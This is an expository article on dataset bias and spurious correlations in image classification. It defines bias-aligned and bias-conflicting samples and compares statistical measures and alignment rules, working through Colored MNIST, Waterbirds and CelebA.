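# Spurious correlations and dataset bias in image classification: bias attributes, bias-aligned samples and bias-conflicting samples

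## How a training set can teach the wrong lesson

In image classification, dataset bias is a dependence between the labels of a training set and some property of the images other than the one the labels name, such as the background, colour, lighting or gender of the person in a photograph. If almost every boat in a collection floats on water, a classifier can do well on that collection by detecting water, but it will then miss a boat on a trailer. Researchers call images that fit such a pattern bias-aligned (the boat on water) and images that break it bias-conflicting (the boat on the trailer, or a lake without a boat). Both terms are common in work on debiasing, the attempt to train classifiers that do not depend on such patterns. Researchers in that field disagree about what bias is. Some define it by the statistics of the data, some by the rule a network learns, and some by the kind of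 relation between the property and the label, such as a non-causal one.

### Labels, attributes and standard training

A supervised image classifier learns from examples. Someone collects images and attaches a label to each, and a training algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a model, nowadays usually a neural network, until its outputs match the labels. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images:

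$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. The average weights every image equally, so if nearly all the images fit a pattern, those images account for nearly all of the average.

The training distribution is the source of the training images, idealised as a probability distribution over pairs of image and label. The test distribution is the source of the images the classifier must label after training. Researchers usually hold back part of a collection for testing, which almost guarantees that the two distributions are the same. A high score on the held-back images is therefore good evidence of how the classifier will perform on more images from the same source, but weak evidence of how it will perform on images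 from elsewhere.

An attribute is a property of an image, such as digit, colour, background or hair colour, that takes one of several values. The target attribute is the one that the classifier should predict, and its value is the label. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes an image by a set of attributes, some of which may be latent, meaning that they are present in the image but nobody has recorded them. A bias attribute is a non-target attribute that predicts the label in the training set. Definitions differ on what other conditions it must meet.

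### The joint table

A training set might contain 90,000 images of handwritten digits in ten colours, with 9,000 images of each digit from 0 to 9. Each digit has its own colour: red for 0, green for 1, blue for 2, and so on up to violet for 9. For each digit, 8,910 images (99%) have that colour, and the other 90 are split evenly among the remaining nine colours, ten to each. Counting the images for every pairing of digit and colour gives the joint table of label against attribute.

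| Digit | Red | Green | Blue | … | Violet | All colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,910 | 10 | 10 | … | 10 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 8,910 | 10 | … | 10 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 8,910 | … | 10 | 9,000 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | … | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| All digits | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | … | 9,000 | 90,000 |

All the competing definitions of bias refer to this table, or to what a learner does with it. Every digit is equally common, and so is every colour, so inspecting the digits or the colours alone would not reveal the bias, which is entirely in how they are paired. Each row shows which colours a given digit comes in, and each column shows which digits a given colour comes with. A classifier can exploit the columns because it sees the colour and has to name the digit.

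Each of the table's 100 cells is a group, meaning all the images that share one label and one value of the bias attribute. The ten groups on the diagonal hold the bias-aligned samples, whose label is the one their colour suggests. The 90 off the diagonal hold the bias-conflicting samples, whose label is a different one. A red 0 is aligned, while a green 0 and a red 7 both conflict, because alignment depends on both the digit and the colour. These informal definitions are enough for this table, and later sections make them precise.

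The conflict ratio is the share of training images that are bias-conflicting, in this case 900 out of 90,000, or 1%. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) uses $\rho$ for the share of bias-conflicting samples, so $\rho = 0.01$ for the table above, while *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) uses it for the share of bias-aligned samples, so $\rho = 0.99$ for the same table.

### A rule that reads only colour

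A rule could ignore shape altogether and answer 0 if the ink is red, 1 if it is green, and so on. On the training set, and on any test set with the same table, this rule is right for every aligned image and wrong for every conflicting one, so it scores 99%, high enough to pass for an excellent digit classifier.

An unbiased evaluation set exposes the colour-only rule because it has equally many images for every pairing of label and bias-attribute value, say 100 images for each of the 100 pairings. The rule is right for the ten bias-aligned pairings and wrong for the other 90, so its accuracy is 10%, the same as random guessing among ten digits. Nam and colleagues also use a bias-conflicting evaluation set, made by removing the bias-aligned images from the unbiased set. The rule scores 0% there, worse than guessing, because the colour always corresponds to a wrong digit.

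The three figures hang together. When the bias attribute has $k$ values, each paired with one label, the aligned cells make up $1/k$ of an unbiased set, so

$$A_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{1}{k}A_{\text{aligned}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)A_{\text{conflicting}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. With ten colours, nine tenths of an unbiased evaluation set is bias-conflicting, and a rule with $A_{\text{aligned}} = 1$ and $A_{\text{conflicting}} = 0$ gets exactly 0.1. Trained networks usually land somewhere between this rule and a true digit reader (50.34% on the unbiased set, in the experiments of Nam and colleagues at the same conflict ratio).

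The standard training objective slightly favours the shape rule over the colour-only rule. A rule that reads shape correctly makes no mistakes on the 90,000 training images, while the colour-only rule makes 900, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy. At a conflict ratio of zero, the two rules tie. A third rule, which uses colour and memorises the 900 exceptions, fits the training set as well as the shape rule but still fails on new conflicting images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey by Steinmann and colleagues, makes the general point that the model receives images and labels but no statement of what makes something a member of its class. Which of the available rules a network learns depends on the network as well as the data.

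A spurious correlation is a dependence between an attribute and the label that the classifier should not rely on. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on data like the training set but fails when the spurious correlation is absent. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation even if no model has learned the corresponding shortcut. The survey also separates two origins of spurious correlations. Some already exist in the world, as with waterbirds, which spend more time near water. Others arise when the images are collected, as when one class happens to come from a photographer who signs his pictures.

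Collecting more images in the same way solves neither problem. *REPAIR* (Li and Vasconcelos, 2019) makes this point about coloured digits. Multiplying every cell in the table by ten leaves the colour-only rule's score at 99%, but it raises the number of conflicting images from 900 to 9,000, which makes them harder to memorise.

### How Colored MNIST and Waterbirds are built

The running example is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, a family of benchmarks made by tinting MNIST, a widely used collection of greyscale handwritten digits. In *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), Kim and colleagues assigned each digit one of ten mean colours. They tinted each training image with a shade drawn from a normal distribution around its digit's mean colour. For each test image, they chose the mean colour at random from the ten. A smaller variance made the bias stronger, because the ten colours overlapped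 less and colour identified the digit more reliably. Li and Vasconcelos coloured their digits in much the same way.

Nam and colleagues kept the random shades and added explicit exceptions. Their recipe fixes the probability of each colour given the digit:

$$p(\text{colour} \mid \text{digit}) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{align}} & \text{for the digit's own colour} \\ p_{\text{conflict}}/9 & \text{for each of the other nine} \end{cases}$$

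The two parameters add up to 1, and $p_{\text{conflict}}$ is the conflict ratio. Setting it to 0.01 gives the proportions in the table above. Nam and colleagues used 60,000 training images, 10,000 test images and conflict ratios of 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%. Their version has separate settings for how often colour and digit disagree and for how clearly the colours can be told apart. A paper that reports results on "Colored MNIST" without giving both settings describes its dataset incompletely.

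In the Waterbirds dataset, the bias attribute is the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, took bird photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which includes a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, so the conflict ratio is 5%.

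The training set has 4,795 images in four groups, the smallest of which, waterbirds on land, has 56. If those 56 are 5% of the waterbirds, the set contains roughly 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, with some 180 of the landbirds on water. Unlike the table for the digits, this one has uneven row and column totals, so percentages calculated by bird type differ from percentages calculated by background. About 95% of waterbirds are on water, but only about 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, because landbirds are so much more numerous that the 5% of them on water make up the other 15%.

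The test set is more balanced, though it is not quite an unbiased evaluation set in the sense defined above. Sagawa and colleagues split the landbirds evenly between the two backgrounds and did the same with the waterbirds, so a rule that uses only the background scores 50%. But this split does not ensure that the two classes are the same size, so a classifier that favours "landbird" can get a higher plain average accuracy than it would on a set with four equal groups.

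Both benchmarks remain in use. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses Waterbirds and a Colored MNIST with a 5% conflict ratio, and adds a variant of the digits that assigns colours to labels differently. A classifier that had learned only the original colour assignment would misclassify nearly every image in such data.

### Worst-group accuracy

A classifier can have a high average accuracy and still do badly on one group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, where each group is a cell of the joint table. It is 0% for the colour-only rule and for a background-only rule on Waterbirds. The accuracy of such a rule on an unbiased set depends on how many values the attribute has (10% with ten colours, 50% with two backgrounds), so that measure is awkward to compare across datasets.

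Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a common image network, on Waterbirds in the standard way and obtained an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. They weighted the four groups in the average by their share of the training set, so it estimates accuracy on new data with the same skewed proportions. Poor accuracy on a rare group barely changes this average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, and a 40% error rate in a group that small lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, since the network classified every training image correctly.

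CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, gives a similar result, although nobody designed its group sizes. With blond hair as the target and gender as the bias attribute, blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy requires the attribute value of every test image and is noisy when a group is small. Sagawa and colleagues give this noise as their reason for balancing the backgrounds in their test set. Unaltered photographs can be evaluated in other ways. On CelebA, Nam and colleagues took the unweighted mean of the accuracies in the four groups, which imitates an unbiased evaluation set without building one. They also assembled a dataset of six actions, each with a typical place (climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater), and had paid workers sort the images.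 The 1,941 training images show the typical pairings and the 654 evaluation images do not, so the evaluation set is close to purely bias-conflicting.

### Two senses of "dataset bias"

The term "dataset bias" is older than the vocabulary of attributes and first referred to differences between whole collections of images. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) asked whether the image datasets of the time represented the visual world. They drew 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known datasets and trained a simple classifier to name the dataset that an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. They also trained recognisers on one dataset and tested them on others. For the task of finding images with cars, the average score fell from 53.4% on the training dataset to 27.5% on the others. Torralba and Efros traced the bias to the choice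 of images, the habits of photographers, inconsistent labels and the selection of negative examples (images without the object).

"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" comes close to the later sense of bias in its discussion of negative set bias. If every boat in a training set appears on water, a classifier may learn to detect the water instead of the boat. The paper's remedy is to add many images of rivers, lakes and seas without boats, which would fill the empty cell for water without a boat in the joint table of class and background.

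By 2022 the meaning of "dataset bias" had changed. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a strong correlation between peripheral attributes and the target class, as when most frogs in a collection are pictured in swamps, and cites Torralba and Efros for the term. The citation fits Torralba and Efros's boat example, but their paper was mostly about differences between datasets, which a single joint table of label and attribute cannot show.

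The older sense is still in use. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test with three large modern collections gathered from the web, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A neural network named the source of unseen images with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3% and twenty human volunteers averaged 45.4%. Liu and He say they mean bias among datasets, which concerns how well each one covers the world, rather than the social biases that can exist within one. They note that a dataset of indoor furniture is mostly free of social bias but still extremely unrepresentative.

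Researchers disagree about what Liu and He's network had learned to detect. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that much of the accuracy comes from image resolution. The datasets differ in the original size of their images, and shrinking images to a common size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by content, without using the dataset names, the groups matched the datasets hardly better than chance. This is a serious objection to treating 84.7% as a measure of how much the datasets differ in content. It does not show that their content is the same, because automatic grouping follows the largest differences among images and could miss smaller ones between datasets. Liu and He had some evidence that their network did learn about content, since the features it learned from naming datasets were somewhat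 useful for recognising objects.

The disagreement also shows how the two senses connect. If the dataset's name is the label and resolution is an attribute, the naming test has a joint table in which resolution predicts the label. For someone who wants to know whether the collections differ in content, resolution is a bias attribute, and a network that relies on it is using a shortcut.

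## Bias as a statistical dependence between attribute and label

On the statistical view of dataset bias, a training set is biased with respect to an attribute if the label and the attribute are dependent, meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probabilities of the labels. Anyone who knows the label and the attribute of every training image can check this by drawing up a joint table like the one for digits and colours. The definition does not refer to a model, so two researchers with the same images and attribute labels must reach the same conclusion even if they later train different networks.

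The best argument for treating bias as a dependence between attribute and label is that a rule based on the attribute alone is useful only if the two are dependent. Let $P(y)$ be the share of training images with label $y$, $P(a)$ the share with attribute value $a$, and $P(y,a)$ the share with both. Label and attribute are independent if $P(y,a) = P(y)P(a)$ for every combination of $y$ and $a$. The mix of labels is then the same for every attribute value, so a rule that looks only at the attribute can do no better than always guessing the most common label, and standard training gains nothing from it. Two attributes can jointly predict a label that neither predicts alone, in which case the argument applies to the pair. Treating bias this way is also practical, because a researcher can see which combinations of label and attribute have too few images, and can collect, drop or reweight images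 before training.

Two variables are either statistically dependent or not, and real training sets are rarely free of all dependence. A definition of bias based on dependence therefore also needs a measure of its strength and a rule for deciding which images go against the pattern. Researchers have proposed several measures and rules. The choice matters little on Waterbirds but a great deal on CelebA.

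### The counts for Waterbirds and CelebA

The training set of Waterbirds has this joint table:

| Waterbirds | Land background | Water background | Both backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Both classes | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

For CelebA, with hair colour as the target attribute and gender as the bias attribute, the table is:

| CelebA | Women | Men | Both genders |
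|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Both classes | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

Sagawa and colleagues give each dataset's total size and the size of its smallest group. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) both list all eight group counts, and their counts match.

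Some other papers list different group counts. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) assigns the four Waterbirds counts to the wrong groups, which makes waterbirds on water the largest group with 3,498 images. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water. These counts appear to come from a new version of the dataset rather than from an error. The training and validation sets together contain 4,615 landbirds and 1,379 waterbirds in both versions, but most validation birds in the newer one have the matching background, whereas the original splits them evenly. Someone seems to have pasted the same birds onto backgrounds again and redivided them between the two sets, though the training proportions barely changed.

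Except where a source is named, the percentages and entropies below are arithmetic on the eight counts in the tables, not published figures.

### Conditional probabilities in two directions

Papers most often quote the probability of the attribute value given the label, $P(a \mid y)$. The 95% for Waterbirds is one such probability and matches the counts, with 1,057 of 1,113 waterbirds on water and 3,498 of 3,682 landbirds on land. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) gives the same kind of figure for CelebA, where over 94% of the blond training images show women (22,880 of 24,267).

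This probability of the attribute given the label is easy to control when building a benchmark, but a classifier predicts in the opposite direction, from the background to the bird. The probability also shows dependence only when compared with the attribute's overall frequency. Women make up 58.1% of all CelebA training images, so 94.3% among blonds is a large excess. If women made up 94.3% of all the images, the same figure would show no dependence.

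The probability of the label given the attribute value, $P(y \mid a)$, runs in the classifier's direction. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(y \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(a)}$$

For waterbirds and water backgrounds, this turns the 95% into the 85% noted earlier ($0.9497 \times 0.2321 / 0.2588 = 0.852$). On land backgrounds, 98.4% of the birds are landbirds. A classifier that relied on the background alone would therefore be much more reliable on land than on water, a difference the 95% figure does not show.

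In *Rethinking Debiasing*, a critique of how the field measures bias, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also argue for conditioning on the attribute, since a harmful bias attribute is usually the one a model picks up more easily. But they object that $P(y \mid a)$ ignores how common the label is overall. In CelebA, 75.8% of women are not blond, compared with 85.1% of all people in the set, so being a woman is negatively associated with non-blond hair. The number of classes also matters because it changes the base rate. In one of their versions of Colored MNIST, Kuang and colleagues gave each colour a 50% chance of appearing with its own digit, which they class as a weak bias. With ten equally common digits, 50% is five times the 10% expected under independence, whereas with two equally common classes it would be exactly what independence predicts.

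Changing the class sizes also affects the two probabilities differently. *HSFM* (2026), for instance, uses a version of CelebA with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. If a researcher drops non-blond images at random until the classes are equal, the share of women among blonds stays at 94.3%, but the share of blonds among women rises from 24.2% to 64.6%.

### Entropy and mutual information

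Conditional probabilities describe one cell at a time. Entropy condenses the whole table into one number. The entropy of the label,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y),$$

measures in bits how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the image. It is 0 if every image has the same label and 1 if there are two equally common labels. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the attribute is known:

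$$H(Y \mid A) = -\sum_{a} P(a)\sum_{y} P(y \mid a)\log_2 P(y \mid a)$$

Nam and colleagues define a biased dataset by two conditions, one of which is $H(Y \mid A) \approx 0$ (the other concerns decision rules). The coloured digits of the running example come close to meeting it, with 0.11 of the 3.32 bits of the label's entropy remaining once the colour is known. In Waterbirds, 0.24 of 0.78 bits remain.

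In CelebA, $H(Y \mid A)$ is far from zero. Hair colour has an entropy of 0.80 bits among women and 0.14 bits among men, for an average of 0.52 bits weighted by their numbers. The entropy is 0.61 bits when gender is unknown, so knowing gender leaves most of the uncertainty. Taken literally, the condition excludes CelebA, although Nam and colleagues use the dataset as an example of gender bias. The condition can also hold when attribute and label are independent. If 99% of the images in a set have the same label, $H(Y)$ is only 0.08 bits, and $H(Y \mid A)$ cannot be higher, whatever the attribute.

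Subtracting removes that second fault. The mutual information of label and attribute is

$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A) = \sum_{y,a} P(y,a)\log_2\frac{P(y,a)}{P(y)P(a)}$$

and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. It comes to 3.21 bits for the coloured digits, 0.54 for Waterbirds and 0.08 for CelebA. Dividing by $H(Y)$ makes datasets with different numbers of classes easier to compare: colour removes 97% of the uncertainty about the digit, background 69% of the uncertainty about the bird, and gender 14% of the uncertainty about hair colour.

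Mutual information also measures how much a classifier can reduce its average training loss by using the attribute alone. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The lowest possible average loss is $H(Y)$ for a predictor with no input and $H(Y \mid A)$ for a predictor given only the attribute, and the mutual information is the difference. On CelebA this difference is small but not zero. A predictor given only the gender minimises its loss by giving "blond" a probability of 24% for women and 2% for men, even though "not blond" remains the better guess for both.

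Mutual information also usefully distinguishes dependence from unequal class sizes. According to *Mind the GAP*, the Waterbirds test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. Landbirds make up 78% of the set, but the mutual information between bird type and background is exactly zero.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of twenty training methods, insist on the same separation. They distinguish spurious correlation from class imbalance (some labels are rare) and attribute imbalance (some attribute values are rare). They mark Waterbirds as having all three, CelebA as having spurious correlation and class imbalance, and MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs in different surroundings, as having spurious correlation only. Their argument starts from the probability that an ideal classifier would assign to a label. They treat an image $x$ as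 made up of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which really indicate the label, and an attribute $a$, and factor the probability as

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The last factor reflects class imbalance. The middle one reflects bias from the attribute, and it equals 1 when the attribute is unrelated to the label. A spurious correlation is present when $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ is far greater than $P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ in training but not in testing. If we ignore the core features, the joint table gives rough values for this ratio of 3.67 for waterbirds on water, 1.62 for blond women and 0.14 for blond men. The definition sets no threshold for "far greater", and 1.62 is a mild case.

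Mutual information has two weaknesses as a measure of bias. It is symmetric, so it gives the same score whether colour is the clue to the digit or the digit is the clue to colour, although a network may use one much more easily than the other. It also averages over attribute values, which can hide a large difference between them.

### Divergence for a single attribute value

That second weakness is the main complaint of Kuang and colleagues. In the benchmarks that researchers design, every attribute value predicts its label about equally well. In data gathered from the world, they found, some values predict the label and others hardly do. They therefore measure bias separately for each value, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the overall mix of labels to the mix found with that value:

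$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid a)\big) = \sum_{y} P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

This quantity, the bias magnitude, is zero when the attribute value leaves the label probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the label distribution given that value moves away from the overall one. On Waterbirds it is 1.39 bits for water and 0.63 for land. On CelebA it is 0.26 bits for men and 0.04 for women, so the dependence is weaker there and comes mainly from how seldom men are blond.

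Kuang and colleagues prefer a divergence to a difference in entropy because two label distributions can have equal entropy and still be very different, as with a 90:10 split and a 10:90 split. In CelebA, learning that the person is a woman brings the split of hair colour closer to even, which raises the entropy from 0.61 to 0.80 bits. Measured by the drop in entropy, "woman" would therefore have a negative effect. This objection applies only to single attribute values. Averaged over all values, the drop in entropy is the mutual information, which is positive whenever the attribute and label are dependent.

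The bias magnitude is infinite if some label never occurs with the attribute value, because $P(y \mid a)$ is then zero for that label. Nam and colleagues' action dataset, whose training images show each action only in its typical place, would have an infinite magnitude for every place. An infinite value may be acceptable for such extreme bias, but it is a defect when a combination of label and attribute value is missing only because there are many combinations and few images. The NICO++ dataset used by Yang and colleagues has 60 classes, six attribute values and 62,657 training images, and its smallest group has no images. At least one attribute value therefore has an infinite magnitude, however evenly the rest of its images are spread over the classes. The measure is also very sensitive when the conflict ratio is close to zero. For the ten coloured digits, it is 5.51 bits at a conflict ratio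 of 1%, and each further halving of the ratio adds about 0.9 bits without limit, while the mutual information can never exceed 3.32 bits.

The infinity comes from the order of the two distributions. The reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P(y \mid a)\,\|\,P(y))$, is always finite because any label that occurs with an attribute value also occurs in the dataset. Its average over the attribute values, weighted by $P(a)$, is the mutual information. On Waterbirds it is 1.25 bits for water and 0.29 bits for land, with a weighted average of 0.54 bits. The reversed form would satisfy every requirement that Kuang and colleagues set for a measure.

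For their proofs they use a simpler substitute, the rise in the probability of the associated label, $P(y \mid a) - P(y)$, divided by its largest possible value, $1 - P(y)$. A score of 1 means that the attribute value guarantees the label. Water scores 0.81 and land 0.93. In CelebA, men score 0.86 for "not blond" and women 0.11 for "blond". (Kuang and colleagues also use a threshold on the magnitude to set some images aside as bias-neutral.)

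The table below collects the values for the two photographic datasets. Entropies, mutual information and divergences are in bits, and each is rounded separately.

| Measure | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| $P(a \mid y)$ | waterbirds on water 95.0%, landbirds on land 95.0% | women among blonds 94.3%, women among non-blonds 51.7% |
| $P(y \mid a)$ | waterbirds on water backgrounds 85.2%, landbirds on land backgrounds 98.4% | blonds among women 24.2%, blonds among men 2.0% |
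| $H(Y)$ | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| $H(Y \mid A)$ | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| $I(Y;A)$ | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| $\rho_a$ | water 1.39, land 0.63 | men 0.26, women 0.04 |

CelebA scores well below Waterbirds on every measure except $P(a \mid y)$ for blonds. A paper that introduces both datasets with "95%" and "94%" makes them sound equally biased.

### Three rules for calling an image aligned

None of these measures determines which images are bias-aligned and which are bias-conflicting. An image is bias-aligned if its bias attribute suggests its label, but "suggests" can mean at least three things.

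- Under the *likeliest-label rule*, an attribute value suggests the label that is most probable given that value. An image is aligned if $y$ maximises $P(y \mid a)$.
- Under the *commonest-attribute rule*, each class has a typical attribute value, the one most frequent within it. An image is aligned if $a$ maximises $P(a \mid y)$.
- Under the *base-rate rule*, an attribute value suggests any label that it makes more probable than before. An image is aligned if $P(y \mid a) > P(y)$.

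On Waterbirds all three sort the images identically. The landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land conflict, which makes 240 of 4,795 images, or 5.0%. On CelebA they disagree about every group but one:

| Group | Images | Likeliest-label rule | Commonest-attribute rule | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | aligned | aligned | conflicting |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | aligned | conflicting | aligned |
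| Blond women | 22,880 | conflicting | aligned | aligned |
| Blond men | 1,387 | conflicting | conflicting | conflicting |
| Conflict ratio | | 14.9% | 41.9% | 44.9% |

Under the most-likely-label rule, every blond person is bias-conflicting, because "not blond" is the better guess for both women and men. The most accurate classifier that used only gender would therefore label everyone "not blond" and be right 85.1% of the time, the same as the best classifier that ignored the image. Under the most-common-attribute rule, every man is bias-conflicting, because women are the majority among blonds and, narrowly, among non-blonds. The base-rate rule pairs women with blond hair and men with other hair colours, which is how people usually describe the bias in CelebA.

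The rules give the same result on Waterbirds because the proportions of its two attributes nearly match. Waterbirds make up 23% of the images and water backgrounds 26%, so almost every image with a water background can show a waterbird. In CelebA, only 15% of the people are blond, while 58% are women. Even if every blond person were a woman, just 26% of the women would be blond, and the most likely label for a woman would still be "not blond". Kuang and colleagues prove more generally that the two values of a binary attribute can both nearly guarantee their labels only if the proportions of attribute and label match.

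The base-rate rule is arguably the right reading of "dependence" because it compares each cell with the count expected under independence. If gender and hair colour were independent, CelebA would have about 14,090 blond women and 10,177 blond men. It actually has 8,790 more blond women and 8,790 fewer blond men than that. The rule also gives the same answer whether it conditions on the attribute or the label, since $P(y \mid a) > P(y)$ holds exactly when $P(a \mid y) > P(a)$.

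The base-rate rule is also the most stable of the three. Suppose again that a researcher drops non-blond images at random until the classes are equal. Blonds are now the majority among women, so under the most-likely-label rule blond women become aligned and non-blond women become conflicting, even though the blond images are the same as before. Equalising the numbers of women and men instead has a similar effect on the most-common-attribute rule, since men then become the majority among non-blonds. Neither change affects the base-rate rule. In a table with two labels and two attribute values, its classification depends only on the odds ratio, which is the product of the two cells on one diagonal divided by the product of the two on the other. Multiplying a whole row or column by a constant does not change that ratio. It is 15 for CelebA and 359 for Waterbirds.

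Under the base-rate rule, conflicting groups are not necessarily rare. The largest group in CelebA, the non-blond women, is conflicting, although independence would predict only about 12% more of them than there are. A debiasing method that looks for conflicting images among the rare or difficult ones would therefore search for the wrong images. It is also hard to choose between the rules using the errors of trained classifiers. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports that the smallest group in the training set generally has the worst test accuracy under standard training. In CelebA that group is the blond men, who are conflicting under all three rules.

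Some researchers have changed the data instead of choosing a rule. *HSFM* introduces a variant called CelebA\*, with 5,000 training images each of blond women and non-blond men and 100 each of blond men and non-blond women. All three rules agree on this variant, and its conflict ratio is 2.0%. Like Waterbirds, it has two large groups and two small ones, whereas in the original CelebA non-blond women are about as common as non-blond men.

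### Groups in place of categories

Sagawa and colleagues avoid the question of which label an attribute value suggests. They work with the groups themselves, the cells $g = (a, y)$ of the joint table. They treat the training distribution as a mixture of group distributions $P_g$, and allow the test distribution to be any other mixture of the same groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

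The weights $q_g$ could repeat the correlation of the training set, remove it or reverse it. The risk of a classifier with parameters $\theta$ is its expected loss under the worst of these mixtures. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on the groups, and an average cannot exceed its largest member, so the worst mixture is the one that puts all its weight on the worst group:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

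Training to minimise this quantity on the training set is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, and the corresponding evaluation metric is worst-group accuracy. Neither requires deciding whether blond women are bias-aligned. They are one of four groups, and their accuracy is the classifier's score if it is the lowest of the four.

Because of this neutrality, a list of groups does not show the direction or strength of any dependence between attribute and label. A table in which the two are independent has as many groups as one in which they are tightly linked. Low accuracy in one group could therefore come from a spurious correlation, a shortage of images or images that are hard to classify. The formulation also has no conflict ratio and does not identify which images contradict the pattern, so methods that need this information must get it elsewhere.

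The number of groups also grows quickly. NICO++ has 360 possible groups, and an empty group has no training loss to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues tested a larger, less accurate set of groups on CelebA. They replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four attributes they regarded as distractions, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Five binary attributes and a binary label make 64 groups. The resulting classifier reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used gender and 37.8% for standard training with the same strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly). So the groups need not be exactly right, at least when a substitute attribute is closely correlated with the true one. Someone must still choose the attributes. CelebA has 40, as *Learning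 to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) notes, and each one other than hair colour has its own joint table with hair colour.

### What papers mean by "conflicting" and "minority"

Many papers use "minority" for the images that others call bias-conflicting, but the word can also refer to group size alone. *Just Train Twice* (2021) counts two minority groups in Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water. *Out of Spuriousity* uses the term only for the smallest group, which excludes the 184 landbirds on water. In CelebA, *Understanding Domain Generalization* identifies three majority groups and one minority group, the blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* cites that share as its evidence of the spurious correlation. Equating "minority" in this sense with "bias-conflicting" gives CelebA a conflict ratio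 of 0.85%, whereas the base-rate rule gives 44.9%.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, code label and attribute as $+1$ or $-1$. Within each class, they call the images with $a = y$ the majority group and those with $a = -y$ the minority group, and they remark that the majority group usually makes up more than half of the class in practice. In CelebA, with blond and woman both coded as $+1$, this is true of the blonds, of whom 94.3% are women, but not of the non-blonds, of whom only 48.3% are men. The coding follows the base-rate rule, while the words "majority" and "minority" follow the most-common-attribute rule, and the two rules disagree on the non-blonds.

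The mismatch also appears in Fazla and Hashemi's theory. They show, for a simplified model of a network, that the spurious feature dominates early training if $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$. Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of images with $a = y$ in the whole training set. For Waterbirds, $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.90, so the spurious feature only has to be slightly stronger than the core feature. For CelebA, it is 0.10, so the spurious feature would have to be nearly ten times as strong.

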